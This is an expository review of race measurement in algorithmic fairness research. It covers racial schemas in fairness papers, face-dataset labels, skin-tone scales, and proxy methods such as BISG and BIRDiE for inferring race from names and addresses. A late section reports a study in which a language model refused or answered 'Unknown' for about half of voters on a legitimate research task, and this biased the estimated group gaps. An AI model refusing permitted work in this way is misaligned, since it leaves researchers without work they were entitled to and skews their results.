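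To allow this comparison, Leavitt has to answer the constitutive objection. Leavitt argues that membership in a race rests on actual or presumed descent, while the racial category also includes the traits associated with it. A white person arrested in a mostly Black neighbourhood is unusual but still white, so a researcher can pair either race with any set of traits. Someone who thinks those traits help determine who counts as white will find this less convincing.

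The within-race effect helps show how an employer's rules affect Black applicants in their actual circumstances, but calling it discrimination requires a further argument, because the employer in the example never looked at race. That argument depends on whether the criterion is relevant to the job, as in *Griggs*, where a diploma requirement excluded most of the company's Black employees.

When the cause is perceived race, the researcher cannot freely choose between these effects, because the result depends on everything a name leads people to believe. Leavitt uses ratings of names to argue that the voting experiment probably did not measure the all-else-equal effect. If employers infer class from names, the same is true of Bertrand and Mullainathan's audit.

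Estimating the within-race effect also requires data on which traits are typical of each group, and those data depend on how race was recorded. People who tick "Hispanic" on a form may differ in language, income and neighbourhood from people voters take to be Hispanic, so the same experiment could yield different estimates under the two ways of classifying people.

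## How race is labelled in fairness papers and face datasets

Researchers ought to explain how they labelled people by race, since the label can change the size of a disparity. Most researchers in algorithmic fairness have not done so. In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) analysed 60 fairness papers that mention race, all published between 2018 and 2020 at FAccT, the field's main academic conference.

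### Fourteen schemas in 24 papers

Of the 60 papers, 24 discussed race without sorting anyone into categories. Another 12 put race into a formula but left the groups abstract, so any two groups could replace the racial ones. The other 24 named specific categories, using 14 different racial schemas between them. Some papers used more than one type, so the counts in the table add up to 26.

| Type of schema | Papers |
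|---|---|
| Black and white | 11 |
| More than two races | 8 |
| White and non-white | 3 |
| Black and non-Black | 2 |
| Skin tone | 2 |

The eight papers with more than two racial categories used nine different lists. Every list included Black and white, seven included Hispanic and five included Asian. None of the 24 papers used the exact US census categories. Critics had accused the field of copying its idea of race from American law, and 27 of the 60 papers described race as a legally protected attribute. Abdu and colleagues conclude that computer science had just as much influence, because its methods are simplest with two groups.

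Four papers switched between schemas. One gave some results for seven categories (Asian, Black, Hispanic, Mixed, White, Other and Unknown), some for five and some for only Black and White. The five-category version dropped Asian and Hispanic, and readers could not tell whether those people were counted as "Other" or excluded. Only one of the four explained why it switched.

Only three of the 24 papers disclosed how they classified multiracial people. One had a "mixed" category, one counted them as "other" and one left them out. The choice can affect the result even when there are few multiracial people. Suppose a lender rejects 30 of 100 Black applicants, 10 of 100 white applicants and 4 of 20 applicants who are both Black and white. The gap in rejection rates is 20 percentage points if the auditor leaves out the last group, 18.3 if the auditor counts them as Black, and 16.7 if the auditor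 counts them in both groups. An auditor who wanted a small gap could pick the third option, and the field's publishing norms would not require them to disclose it.

### The reasons researchers gave

Nine of the 24 papers gave a reason for their schema, as did four papers that named no specific categories. Some gave several.

| Kind of reason | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the setting | 5 | The categories reflect racial divisions in the United States |
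| Earlier research | 4 | Dermatologists use the same scale of skin types |
| Available data | 4 | A city attorney's office had recorded race and ethnicity in one field |
| Technical limits | 4 | Some algorithms accept only two groups |
| Scientific rigour | 3 | Different coders put people in the same categories |

One team had no data on race or any other sensitive attribute, so it used the first yes-or-no column in the dataset instead. This may be enough to check that an algorithm runs, but readers can't learn anything about race from the results.

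Abdu and colleagues want every paper to explain why its categories are relevant to the problem it studies. Papers can meet that standard with different schemas, but readers usually cannot tell whether a schema suits the study or was merely convenient.

Abdu chose and coded the papers alone, so it is unclear how much a second reader would have agreed. The sample covers only the first three years of one conference, and Abdu and colleagues do not claim that their findings hold for the rest of the field. Some researchers may also have had good reasons that they did not write down.

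### Later counts

Studies that use the Broward County data also tend to reduce race to two groups. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 69 papers that used the data. Ten did not give enough information to reconstruct what the researchers had done with race. Of the other 59, 53 reduced the sheriff's six categories to two, most often by deleting everyone who was not Black or white. Only one paper kept all six, and only that paper kept Asian and Native American defendants as separate groups. The papers date from 2021 or earlier, but Simson and colleagues found largely the same practices in papers from 2023.

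To see whether such choices matter, Simson and colleagues used another popular dataset, on a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing, which nine papers had prepared in seven different ways. They trained 13 models on each version and ranked them by performance and by fairness. The performance rankings were similar across versions, with an average correlation of 0.75, but the average for the fairness rankings was 0.04, so knowing which model was fairest in one version barely helped predict which was fairest in another. None of the versions involved race, and the test was extreme because some versions compared age groups while others compared jobs or marital status.

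A much larger survey suggests that vague descriptions are still common. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 254 papers they identified as focusing on race, 137 referred only to "racial or ethnic minorities" without naming any. The full papers may be more specific, so this is not a count of the racial schemas they use.

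### Do face datasets agree about race?

Researchers use datasets of faces to check whether software such as face recognition works equally well for everyone. The people who build these datasets usually collect photographs from the web and have annotators judge each person's race from the photograph. The labels therefore record observed race, but annotators for different datasets may separate the racial categories differently.

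Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, compared four datasets that use the categories Black, white, Asian and South Asian. They trained a classifier on each dataset, reasoning that it would learn the annotators' unwritten rules, and then ran all four on the same faces. The table gives the share of faces on which each classifier matched the annotators' label.

| Classifier's training data | New faces from the same dataset | Average for the other three datasets |
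|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90% | 72% |
| RFW | 93% | 81% |
| FairFace | 86% | 81% |
| LAOFIW | 81% | 77% |

The classifiers did far better than guessing, so the datasets must have much in common. But every classifier did worse on other datasets than on its own. Either the annotators followed different rules, or the other datasets contained kinds of faces the classifier had not been trained on. BFW, for example, has 20,000 photographs of only 800 people.

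To separate these explanations, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If classifiers agree 85% of the time and chance would produce 25%, $\kappa$ is 0.8. Classifiers trained on thirds of one dataset generally agreed with each other more than classifiers trained on four whole datasets did, although they had seen far fewer faces. LAOFIW, the smallest dataset, was the exception. Khan and Fu take this as evidence that the datasets follow different rules. It is not conclusive, because the thirds of a dataset also contain the same kinds of people and photographs, so classifiers trained on them may make similar guesses about unfamiliar faces.

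In the two datasets with several photographs of each person, the classifiers consistently agreed about some people and disagreed about others. Agreement also varied by racial category. Khan and Fu then collected photographs of eight ethnic groups, with two groups from the regions associated with each category.

| Category | Average agreement ($\kappa$) | Ethnic group with more agreement | Ethnic group with less agreement |
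|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.78 | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
| Asian | 0.73 | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |
| South Asian | 0.65 | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |
| White | 0.62 | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |

"White" was the least stable category. White Americans almost always classify themselves the same way when the Census Bureau asks twice, but the category is much less stable when annotators label photographs from around the world. Each ethnic sample contains only 27 to 49 faces, so the figures are rough, but the differences within each category are large.

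### Why agreement is not enough

The classifiers agreed most about who was "Black", and Khan and Fu suspect this is because all four datasets are built on the same narrow idea of what a Black person looks like. Most African Americans have ancestors from West or Central Africa. If the datasets draw heavily on American photographs, classifiers trained on them will agree about people with that ancestry and disagree about Ethiopians, which is what happened. In measurement terms, the label is fairly reliable but leaves out part of the construct.

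A label as broad as "Black" could hide a disparity from an auditor. Suppose a face recognition system fails for 2% of Gambians and 10% of Ethiopians. A dataset with equal numbers of Black, white, Asian and South Asian faces looks balanced, but if its Black faces are all of West African descent, the auditor will report a failure rate of about 2% for Black people.

Agreement between human annotators is also weak evidence of how the people in the photographs identify. It is useful evidence in a study of how strangers perceive people, provided the annotators resemble those strangers. One paper in the FAccT sample defended its racial categories on the ground that different annotators could apply them reliably. Researchers disagree on how to classify Filipinos. Mickel cites studies that count them as Asian and another that counts them as Hispanic.

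### From race to skin tone

Some researchers avoid racial labels by classifying faces by skin type instead. The best-known example is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that predict a person's gender from a photograph. They used pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

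Buolamwini and Gebru, whose reasons Abdu and colleagues quote, used skin type because they considered racial and ethnic labels "unstable" and skin type more visually precise. Skin type was also relevant to the technology, because default camera settings are calibrated for lighter skin.

"Gender Shades" labelled its photographs with the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess the risk of skin cancer. Thomas Fitzpatrick devised it in the 1970s to describe how easily skin burns and tans. The original version covered only white skin, and the types for brown and black skin came later. The six-point scale therefore distinguishes light skin more finely than dark skin, which is a weakness in a study of whether software fails on dark skin.

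The sociologist Ellis Monk developed a ten-shade skin tone scale, which Google released in 2022. Candice Schumann and colleagues tested how well people could apply it in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023). Trained annotators could reliably match an expert's ratings, even in difficult lighting. But annotators from different parts of the world differed systematically in how they used the scale, and hiring more annotators from one region would not remove this difference. Schumann and colleagues recommend getting several ratings of each image from a diverse group of annotators.

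Both scales run from light to dark, but skin also varies in hue. In *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023), William Thong and two co-authors proposed measuring both from the colours in the image. They used a standard colour system in which $L^*$ is lightness, $a^*$ runs from green to red and $b^*$ runs from blue to yellow. The hue angle is

$$h = \arctan\left(\frac{b^*}{a^*}\right),$$

and a larger angle means yellower skin. Suppose two people both have an $L^*$ of 60. One has $a^* = 15$ and $b^* = 15$, which gives an angle of 45°, while the other has $a^* = 10$ and $b^* = 20$, which gives about 63°. A light-to-dark scale would put them together. Thong and his co-authors found that adding hue revealed biases in datasets and models that lightness alone had missed. These measurements describe the skin as it appears in the image, so a change of lighting can alter them.

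### What skin tone leaves out

Skin tone suits studies of cameras and pulse oximeters because both devices respond to light from the skin. But software that analyses faces also responds to their shape. An Icelandic and a Korean person may have equally light skin, yet Khan and Fu's classifiers agreed almost perfectly on how to label each group and usually put the two groups in different categories. If a program worked badly for Koreans but well for Icelanders, an audit by skin tone could average the two groups together and miss the difference.

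Skin tone is an even worse guide to how people treat each other. Mickel notes that in Latin America people with similar skin tones may be classified differently because of their hair or facial features.

Researchers sometimes treat skin colour and race as interchangeable. Abdu and colleagues found a 2020 paper that cited earlier work, including *Gender Shades*, for using skin colour "as a surrogate for race membership". In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru had chosen skin type partly to avoid unstable racial labels, but the later paper used their choice to justify a measure of race. Hanna and colleagues recommend that researchers who group people by physical features keep those groups distinct from racial categories and explain how they assigned people to each group.

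### Asking the people in the photographs

Annotators have to guess a person's race when nobody has asked that person to describe themselves. People whose photographs are taken from the web usually haven't been asked for consent either. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, point out that collecting images without consent can break privacy law, and that the makers of prominent datasets have had to change or withdraw them.

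Researchers at Sony AI built an alternative, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). According to Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025), the dataset contains more than 10,000 images of nearly 2,000 people from over 80 countries or areas, all of whom consented and were paid. Participants reported information about themselves, including their ancestry and pronouns. According to a Nature Asia summary, the researchers compared FHIBE with 27 existing datasets and found that it had more self-reported information about its participants.

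The dataset also records the camera and conditions such as lighting and distance (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*), which helps an auditor work out why a program fails. If errors are common for dark-skinned people only in dim light, exposure may be the cause, but if they are equally common in bright light, the cause is probably something else.

A study of observed race would still need annotators. FHIBE is also small for its breadth, averaging fewer than 25 people per country or area. If a program fails for 10% of a group, an estimate from a sample of 25 people will typically be off by 6 percentage points. FHIBE's makers found it difficult and expensive to produce, so larger datasets may take a long time to appear.

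### Who is in a broad category?

Even a carefully recorded label can mislead if the category is too broad. Mickel demonstrated this with the COMPAS data by training six versions of a simple model to predict reoffending. None used race as an input, but each was trained on a different mix of racial groups, such as white and Hispanic defendants or Black and Hispanic defendants. The white and Hispanic mix and a mix of all the groups would both count as "white and non-white".

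Overall accuracy hardly changed, ranging from 67.4% to 68.0%. It varied more within groups, from 61.8% to 64.7% for Hispanic defendants and from 62.3% to 65.2% for those marked "Other". However, judging by Mickel's rates, the test included only about 102 Hispanic defendants and 69 marked "Other", so each range reflects a difference of only two or three people. The result for Black defendants is more reliable. Among the roughly 305 who did not reoffend, false alarms ranged from 106 to 127, depending on the training data.

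Those differences arise because the models differ. Mickel's figures also show the effect of changing only the definition of "non-white" while keeping the model the same. The table uses the model trained on everyone, which wrongly flagged 15% of white defendants who did not reoffend. The counts are calculated from the published rates and exclude the few Asian and Native American defendants.

| Who counts as non-white | False alarms among those who did not reoffend | Gap from white defendants |
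|---|---|---|
| Hispanic and "Other" | 23 of 98 (23%) | 8 points |
| Black, Hispanic and "Other" | 144 of 403 (36%) | 21 points |

Two auditors using the same model and the same records could report gaps between white and non-white defendants that differ by a factor of more than two. Changing the training data has a much smaller effect.

### Documenting the choice

Mickel proposes that the makers of datasets and models fill in a form, called a CIRCSheet, to explain their racial categories. Its questions cover five subjects:

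- **Categories:** which ones the makers used and why, and whom the categories might hide.
- **Assignment:** who decided each person's category, and whether they considered appearance or cultural background.
- **Cultural context:** which society the categories come from, and whether anyone will use the data elsewhere.
- **Multiracial people and groups that span several races:** whether someone can have more than one label, and how the makers classified Afro-Latinos, for instance.
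- **The people involved:** what the makers and annotators knew about the society in question, and whom they consulted.

Mickel developed the form in conversation with scholars of race, but did not test whether using it leads to better datasets. Mickel also acknowledges that people could fill it in mechanically.

Mickel's trial of the form on the COMPAS data shows how hard it is to fill in after the data has been collected. The dataset treats "Hispanic" as a race, but many of the other answers are "unclear" or "unknown", including how it handled people of more than one race. Later researchers can at least see these gaps in the completed form, but only the people who collect the data can fill them, and they have to do it during collection.

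## Race inferred from names and addresses

Many organisations that need to compare racial groups have no data on race. American lenders must record race on mortgage applications, but federal rules generally bar them from asking about it for other credit, such as car loans and credit cards. The same rules forbid lenders to discriminate by race, so auditors usually check for discrimination using proxy race, a label or probability inferred from other data, mostly names and addresses.

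In 2013 two federal agencies obtained a $98 million settlement from Ally, a car lender, partly on the basis of borrowers' inferred race. Republican staff in Congress later called the method "junk science". *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2024) reports that Meta has adopted a version of the method to reduce racial bias in showing advertisements, and that a federal appeals court has upheld its use in voting rights cases.

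Insurance regulators are now considering inferred race too. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, describe a draft rule for life insurance that Colorado published in September 2023. Each year, insurers would infer applicants' race from their names and addresses, then test whether approvals and premiums differed by race after allowing for age, gender, tobacco use and the type and size of policy. If a gap was large and statistically significant, the insurer would have to find out which of its data caused it. New York's July 2024 guidance prescribes no method, but it accepts race "reasonably inferred using accepted statistical methodologies".

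### From a surname and an address to a probability

The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers developed to study disparities in healthcare. Let $r$ be a race, $s$ a surname and $g$ an area. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(r \mid s, g) = \frac{P(g \mid r, s)\,P(r \mid s)}{\sum_{k} P(g \mid k, s)\,P(k \mid s)},$$

where the sum covers every race $k$.

The Census Bureau publishes the racial make-up of common surnames, which supplies $P(r \mid s)$. It does not publish $P(g \mid r, s)$, such as the share of Black people named Williams who live in a particular area. BISG replaces this with $P(g \mid r)$, the share of all Black people who live there:

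$$P(r \mid s, g) \approx \frac{P(g \mid r)\,P(r \mid s)}{\sum_{k} P(g \mid k)\,P(k \mid s)}.$$

Suppose that half the people with a surname are Black and half are white, and that an area is home to 0.0004 of all Black people and 0.0001 of all white people. For someone with that surname in that area,

$$P(\text{Black}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.0004}{0.5 \times 0.0004 + 0.5 \times 0.0001} = 0.8.$$

In a country of 40 million Black people and 200 million white people, an area with 16,000 Black residents and 20,000 white residents is mostly white, but it is home to 4 in every 10,000 Black people and 1 in every 10,000 white people. If 100,000 Black people and 100,000 white people share a surname, then at those rates about 40 of the Black people and 10 of the white people live in the area, so about 40 of the 50 residents with that surname are Black.

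A common variant, BIFSG, also uses first names by multiplying each term by $P(f \mid r)$, the share of people of race $r$ who have first name $f$. If 0.001 of Black people and 0.004 of white people have this person's first name, the probability that the person is Black falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

### When neighbours share more than a race

BISG assumes that surname and location are independent among people of the same race. Greengard and Gelman point out that relatives often live near each other, and that broad racial categories combine groups with different surnames and neighbourhoods. For example, many residents of Fort Lee, New Jersey, have Korean surnames, but Chinese surnames are far more common among Asian residents of nearby Manhattan.

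Suppose a town is home to 0.02% of all Asian Americans, 0.01% of all white Americans and 0.1% of all Korean Americans. If a resident has a surname split evenly between Korean and white people, BISG gives a 67% probability that the resident is Asian. The correct figure is 91%, because the calculation should use the share of Korean Americans who live in the town, not the share of all Asian Americans.

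To isolate the error caused by BISG's independence assumption, Greengard and Gelman calculated every input from Florida's voter file, where people report their race. BISG underestimated the number of Hispanic voters in 88% of counties, and by at least a quarter in nearly half of them. Their correction adjusts the predictions to match the known racial make-up of a state's voters and the known number of people with each surname in each county. In a separate test on Florida voters in 2020, it reduced the average error in the size of each group from 10% to 4%.

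Argyle and Barber also found, in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, that BISG was most likely to misclassify members of minorities as white if they lived in wealthy, highly educated and politically active areas. Newer models still make this error, but less often. In *STRATA*, Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor (2025) present a neural network built at their company that processes names letter by letter and combines them with neighbourhood data. On about 981,000 voters in three southern states, it misclassified 17.8% of non-white people as white, compared with 28.0% for BISG.

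### How wrong labels shrink a gap

Suppose a lender approves 50% of Black applicants and 70% of white applicants. An auditor with no race data uses a proxy. Of the people it labels Black, 80% are Black and 20% are white. Of the people it labels white, 90% are white and 10% are Black. If the mislabelled people have the same approval rates as the rest of their race, the auditor will find these rates:

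- **Labelled Black:** $0.8 \times 50\% + 0.2 \times 70\% = 54\%$
- **Labelled white:** $0.9 \times 70\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 68\%$

The measured gap is 14 percentage points instead of 20. The formula from the police-search example gives the same answer. The two labelled groups are 80% and 10% Black, so the measured gap is $(0.8 - 0.1) \times 20 = 14$ points.

Xin and colleagues extend this to regressions with several groups, the form of test in Colorado's draft. If $\beta_k$ is the true average premium for group $k$, the expected average for the people labelled $j$ is

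$$\tilde{\beta}_j = \frac{\sum_k n_{k \to j}\,\beta_k}{\tilde{n}_j},$$

where $n_{k \to j}$ is the number of people from group $k$ who get label $j$, and $\tilde{n}_j$ is the total number with that label. Each estimate is therefore a mixture of several groups' averages, in proportions set by the proxy's mistakes.

Xin and colleagues examined this effect in data on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. They matched each voter with the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age group and gender in the same ZIP code. The average premium was $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters. BIFSG labelled 81% of voters correctly, but 22% of those it labelled Black were white, and 11% of those it labelled white were Black. Mixing the true averages in these proportions reduces the gap to $1.71.

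Xin and colleagues also prove that labelling mistakes must shrink the differences between groups if, for every pair of groups, equal numbers of people are mislabelled in each direction. BIFSG labelled 140,072 Black voters white and only 82,036 white voters Black, a fairly lopsided exchange that they describe as comparatively balanced.

### Why a proxy can also exaggerate a gap

When Xin and colleagues compared the actual premiums of the people labelled Black and white, the gap was $3.42, which is larger than the true gap. The calculation that gave $1.71 wrongly treats mislabelled people as typical of their race. A person's address affects both the label and the premium. White people whom BIFSG labels Black tend to live in Black neighbourhoods, where premiums are higher, and Black people whom it labels white tend to live in white neighbourhoods, where premiums are lower.

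After adjusting for age, gender and the neighbourhood's income, poverty and unemployment, the proxy still overstated the gap, giving $2.27 compared with $1.74 by self-reported race. These premiums vary only by ZIP code, age and gender, so location probably matters more here than it would in an insurer's own records. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the proxy slightly understated the unadjusted gap with white voters, so an auditor can't assume that a proxy errs in the same direction for every group, even within one dataset.

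In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) use the example of a town with two neighbourhoods to explain the upward error. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people from Group A and 30 from Group B, and the poor one has the reverse. An auditor who knows only people's addresses can use thresholding or weighting. Thresholding gives each person the most likely label, so everyone in the rich neighbourhood counts as Group A. Weighting counts each person there as 0.7 of a member of Group A and 0.3 of a member of Group B.

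The table gives the gap in approval rates, in percentage points, for three lenders. The first two are Chen and colleagues' examples, and the third is added here.

| Lender's policy | True gap | Thresholding | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and no one in the poor one | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Favours Group B among neighbours (80% to 70% in the rich area, 30% to 20% in the poor one) | 10 | 46 | 18 |
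| Favours Group A among neighbours (80% to 60% in the rich area, 40% to 20% in the poor one) | 36 | 48 | 19 |

With the first lender, thresholding counts 30 approved members of Group B as Group A, and 30 rejected members of Group A as Group B. Weighting gets the right answer because this lender approves neighbours at the same rate regardless of race. The third lender, the kind an auditor would most want to catch, approves neighbours at different rates depending on their race, and weighting misses nearly half of the gap.

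Chen and colleagues give a formula for the error in the weighted approval rate of group $u$. With a large enough sample, it is

$$-\frac{E[\text{Cov}(\mathbf{1}\{A = u\},\, Y \mid Z)]}{P(A = u)},$$

where $Y$ is approval, $Z$ is the information behind the proxy and the covariance measures how strongly belonging to the group goes with approval among people with the same $Z$. For the third lender, the covariance for Group A is $0.7 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.042$ in both neighbourhoods. Dividing by 0.5 makes the rate for Group A 8.4 points too low. The rate for Group B is too high by the same amount, so the gap falls from 36 points to about 19.

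Both errors appeared in real mortgage data. Chen and colleagues took about 17 million applications from 2011 and 2012 that included self-reported race, then estimated racial gaps as if they knew only the racial make-up of each applicant's neighbourhood. Thresholding overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% certainty increased the share of unlabelled applicants from 6.5% to 63% and made the overstatement worse. Chen and colleagues warn against simply choosing the lower threshold, because its smaller error came from two opposite errors that happened to offset each other.

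### Small-business loans

*Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2023) found that BISG understated racial disparities in small-business lending, where lenders did not collect applicants' race. The study focused on Black borrowers, whom BISG identifies poorly. Many Black and white Americans share surnames, largely because of slavery, so surnames are less useful for identifying Black people than for identifying Hispanic or Asian people. Among borrowers in a pandemic loan programme who had reported their race, BISG made more than two mistakes for every Black borrower it identified correctly.

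The researchers wanted a better race label for about 12,000 applicants to Lendio, an online loan marketplace. They found the applicants' LinkedIn photographs, trained a classifier to judge whether each person was Black, and had people review its output. Lenders' approval rate for Black applicants was 2.3 percentage points lower than for others by this measure, but only 1.3 points lower by BISG, a 43% smaller gap.

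Greenwald and colleagues suggest that lenders may be responding to the way regulators check them. A lender that knows a regulator will use BISG can narrow the measured gap by approving more people with a high BISG probability of being Black, whether or not they are Black. In support, they find that banks looked better when race was inferred with BISG rather than from photographs, while the opposite was true of online fintech lenders, which are more lightly regulated.

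However, ordinary mislabelling could produce a gap of about this size. In the pandemic loan data, the correlation between BISG's label and self-reported race was 0.52. If a proxy with that correlation makes equal numbers of mistakes in each direction, and the mistakes are unrelated to approval, the measured gap will be 52% of its true size. The Lendio gap fell to 57%. The comparison is rough because the correlation comes from different borrowers, but the smaller gap alone is not evidence of gaming.

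The choice of measure could also affect who gets loans. Greenwald and colleagues estimate that if regulators switched from BISG to the race visible in photographs, lenders would approve more Black borrowers and move some lending to richer areas with fewer Black households, because BISG tends to overlook Black borrowers there.

### Bounds, and a way to undo the mixing

One response is to report a range of possible disparities instead of a single estimate. Nathan Kallus and two co-authors showed in 2022 that a proxy is generally not enough to determine a disparity, but that an auditor can calculate the range consistent with the data. For the third lender in the table, the auditor knows that 74 of the 100 people in the rich neighbourhood got loans. Only 26 did not, so at least 4 of the 30 members of Group B there must have been approved, and possibly all 30 were. In the poor neighbourhood, anywhere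 from none to all of the 26 people approved could have been members of Group B. Group B's overall approval rate is therefore between 4% and 56%, and the gap is anywhere from 12 points in Group B's favour to 92 points in Group A's.

These bounds require accurate probabilities but no assumption about how race affects approval, so they are trustworthy but often too wide to be useful. They are narrow only when the proxy's information nearly determines either people's race or the outcome. For the first lender, who decides only by neighbourhood, the upper and lower bounds are both 40 points.

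An auditor can narrow the range by judging how wrong the probabilities might be. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, give a method for this that also covers error rates. Suppose a medical algorithm misses 25% of all ill patients, and the estimate weighted by BISG probabilities is 30% for Black patients, who make up a fifth of those who are ill. If the probabilities of being Black are 2 percentage points too high, on average, among the missed patients and correct among the others, the estimate is 1.75 percentage points too high. The auditor repeats this calculation for every plausible level of error and reports the lowest and highest results.

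Reaching a single answer requires some assumption. Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) prove in *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information* that it is impossible to assess the fairness of a ranking from proxy labels without one.

BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation) makes an assumption about surnames. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, assume that surname does not predict the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same area and share any other recorded traits. The approval rate for each surname in an area is then a mixture of the area's racial approval rates, in proportions that BISG supplies:

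$$P(Y \mid g, s) = \sum_r P(Y \mid r, g)\,P(r \mid g, s).$$

Suppose that people with one surname are 80% Black and 20% white and have an approval rate of 54%, while people with another surname in the same area are 10% Black and 90% white and have a rate of 68%. If $b$ and $w$ are the unknown rates for Black and white people, then

$$0.8b + 0.2w = 54\%, \qquad 0.1b + 0.9w = 68\%.$$

The only solution is $b = 50\%$ and $w = 70\%$, which recovers the true gap of 20 points rather than the 14 found by simply comparing labels. Thousands of surnames give far more equations than unknowns, and the equations will not agree exactly because of chance variation. BIRDiE therefore fits a statistical model to them that also keeps every rate between 0 and 100%.

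| Method | Assumption, besides accurate probabilities | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | Among people with the same name and address, race makes no difference to the outcome | A lender treats Black and white neighbours differently |
| BIRDiE | Among people of the same race and area, surname makes no difference to the outcome | An employer reacts to the name itself, or a broad category hides groups with different surnames and outcomes |
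| Bounds | None | The range may be too wide to be useful |

The category "Asian" includes people whose families came from India and people whose families came from Vietnam. A surname can indicate which, and the two groups may have different incomes. McCartan and colleagues provide a way to check how much such problems matter.

Weighting is useful for auditing software when the proxy includes all the information a program uses. Knowing someone's race would then not help predict the program's decision, so weighting gives the right gap in approvals. This does not extend to false positive rates or other comparisons with what people later did, because their behaviour can still be related to race among people for whom the program has the same information.

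McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on North Carolina's voter file, which records both race and party. The share of Black voters registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher than the share of white voters. The most popular method based on BISG alone estimated this gap at 24.1 points, and BIRDiE estimated it at 48.5.

### Language models and refusals

Researchers have begun using language models to infer people's race from their names. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, compared three language models with older tools on 19,998 North Carolina voters who had reported their race. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

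Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, appeared to be the most accurate, but its advantage over an older neural network called pyethnicity came from skipping hard names. Haiku labelled only half of the voters, refusing or answering "Unknown" for the rest, and 89% of its labels were correct. Pyethnicity was correct for 90% of the voters Haiku labelled, and for 94% of the half about whom pyethnicity was most confident.

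Haiku left 75% of Black voters and 68% of white voters unlabelled, but only 18% of Hispanic voters. In a trial on 200 names, it labelled about half when the researchers asked for "race/ethnicity" but 1% when they asked for "ethnic or cultural background". Adding each voter's county gave Haiku more information about race, yet it then labelled fewer people, perhaps because the request looked more like a question about an identifiable person.

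Errors in the estimated gaps between racial groups are a larger problem for an auditor. Pipal and colleagues used each tool to estimate the differences between Black and white voters in party registration and age. The figures below are calculated from their true values and reported errors.

| Method | Black voters' lead in Democratic registration (points) | White voters' lead in average age (years) |
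|---|---|---|
| Self-reported race | 52.9 | 4.3 |
| BISG, most likely label | 28.9 | 1.6 |
| pyethnicity, most likely label | 27.2 | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.8 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.8 | 5.7 |
| BISG, weighting | 22.2 | 1.0 |
| BIRDiE | 54.9 | 3.8 |

Across all the tools they tested, using the most likely label understated the registration gap by 36% to 65%. Haiku had the smallest error on registration and the largest on age. Of its six-year error in the age gap, 4.4 years came from which voters it labelled. The Black voters for whom it answered "Unknown" were 55 years old on average, compared with 50 for all Black voters, so the ones it labelled were younger than average. Correcting for the number of unlabelled people in each race would not fix this, because the error comes from which members of a race are unlabelled.

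Using pyethnicity to label the voters that Haiku skipped almost eliminated the error in the age gap. However, this combination understated the registration gap by 26 points, more than Haiku did alone, which shows that a tool can pass a check on one outcome and still fail on another.

BIRDiE was the only method that came close on registration, but its accuracy depended on the settings. When Pipal and colleagues used probabilities based on surnames alone and let the rates vary by county, BIRDiE understated the gap by up to 12 points. With detailed neighbourhood data, every version came within 2.3 points. They suggest that auditors run several versions and treat wide disagreement as a warning, a check that does not require knowing anyone's race. Agreement would be less informative, since all the versions could share an error. The test also covers only two outcomes in one state. Among neighbours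 of the same race, surname may tell us little about party, but it could tell us more about lending or hiring outcomes.

### What should a proxy be checked against?

Most of these tests compare a proxy's results with the race people report for themselves. BISG suits that standard because its inputs come from census answers, but it also has the limits of the census's categories. In Xin and colleagues' data, BIFSG correctly labelled only 13% of the voters who were not Asian, Black, Hispanic or white, and none of the tools that Pipal and colleagues tested could identify such people. If the 2030 census does not ask about race, future versions of BISG will have to use other surveys or older counts.

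Anyone who tests against self-reports also assumes that self-classification is the dimension of race that matters for the audit. Greenwald and colleagues chose photographs because they wanted to know how lenders would perceive an applicant. This measure of observed race correlated at 0.87 with self-reported race among the pandemic borrowers. Greenwald and colleagues do not treat the remaining disagreement as error, and they write that they do not consider any of their measures to be the "truth" in a fundamental sense.

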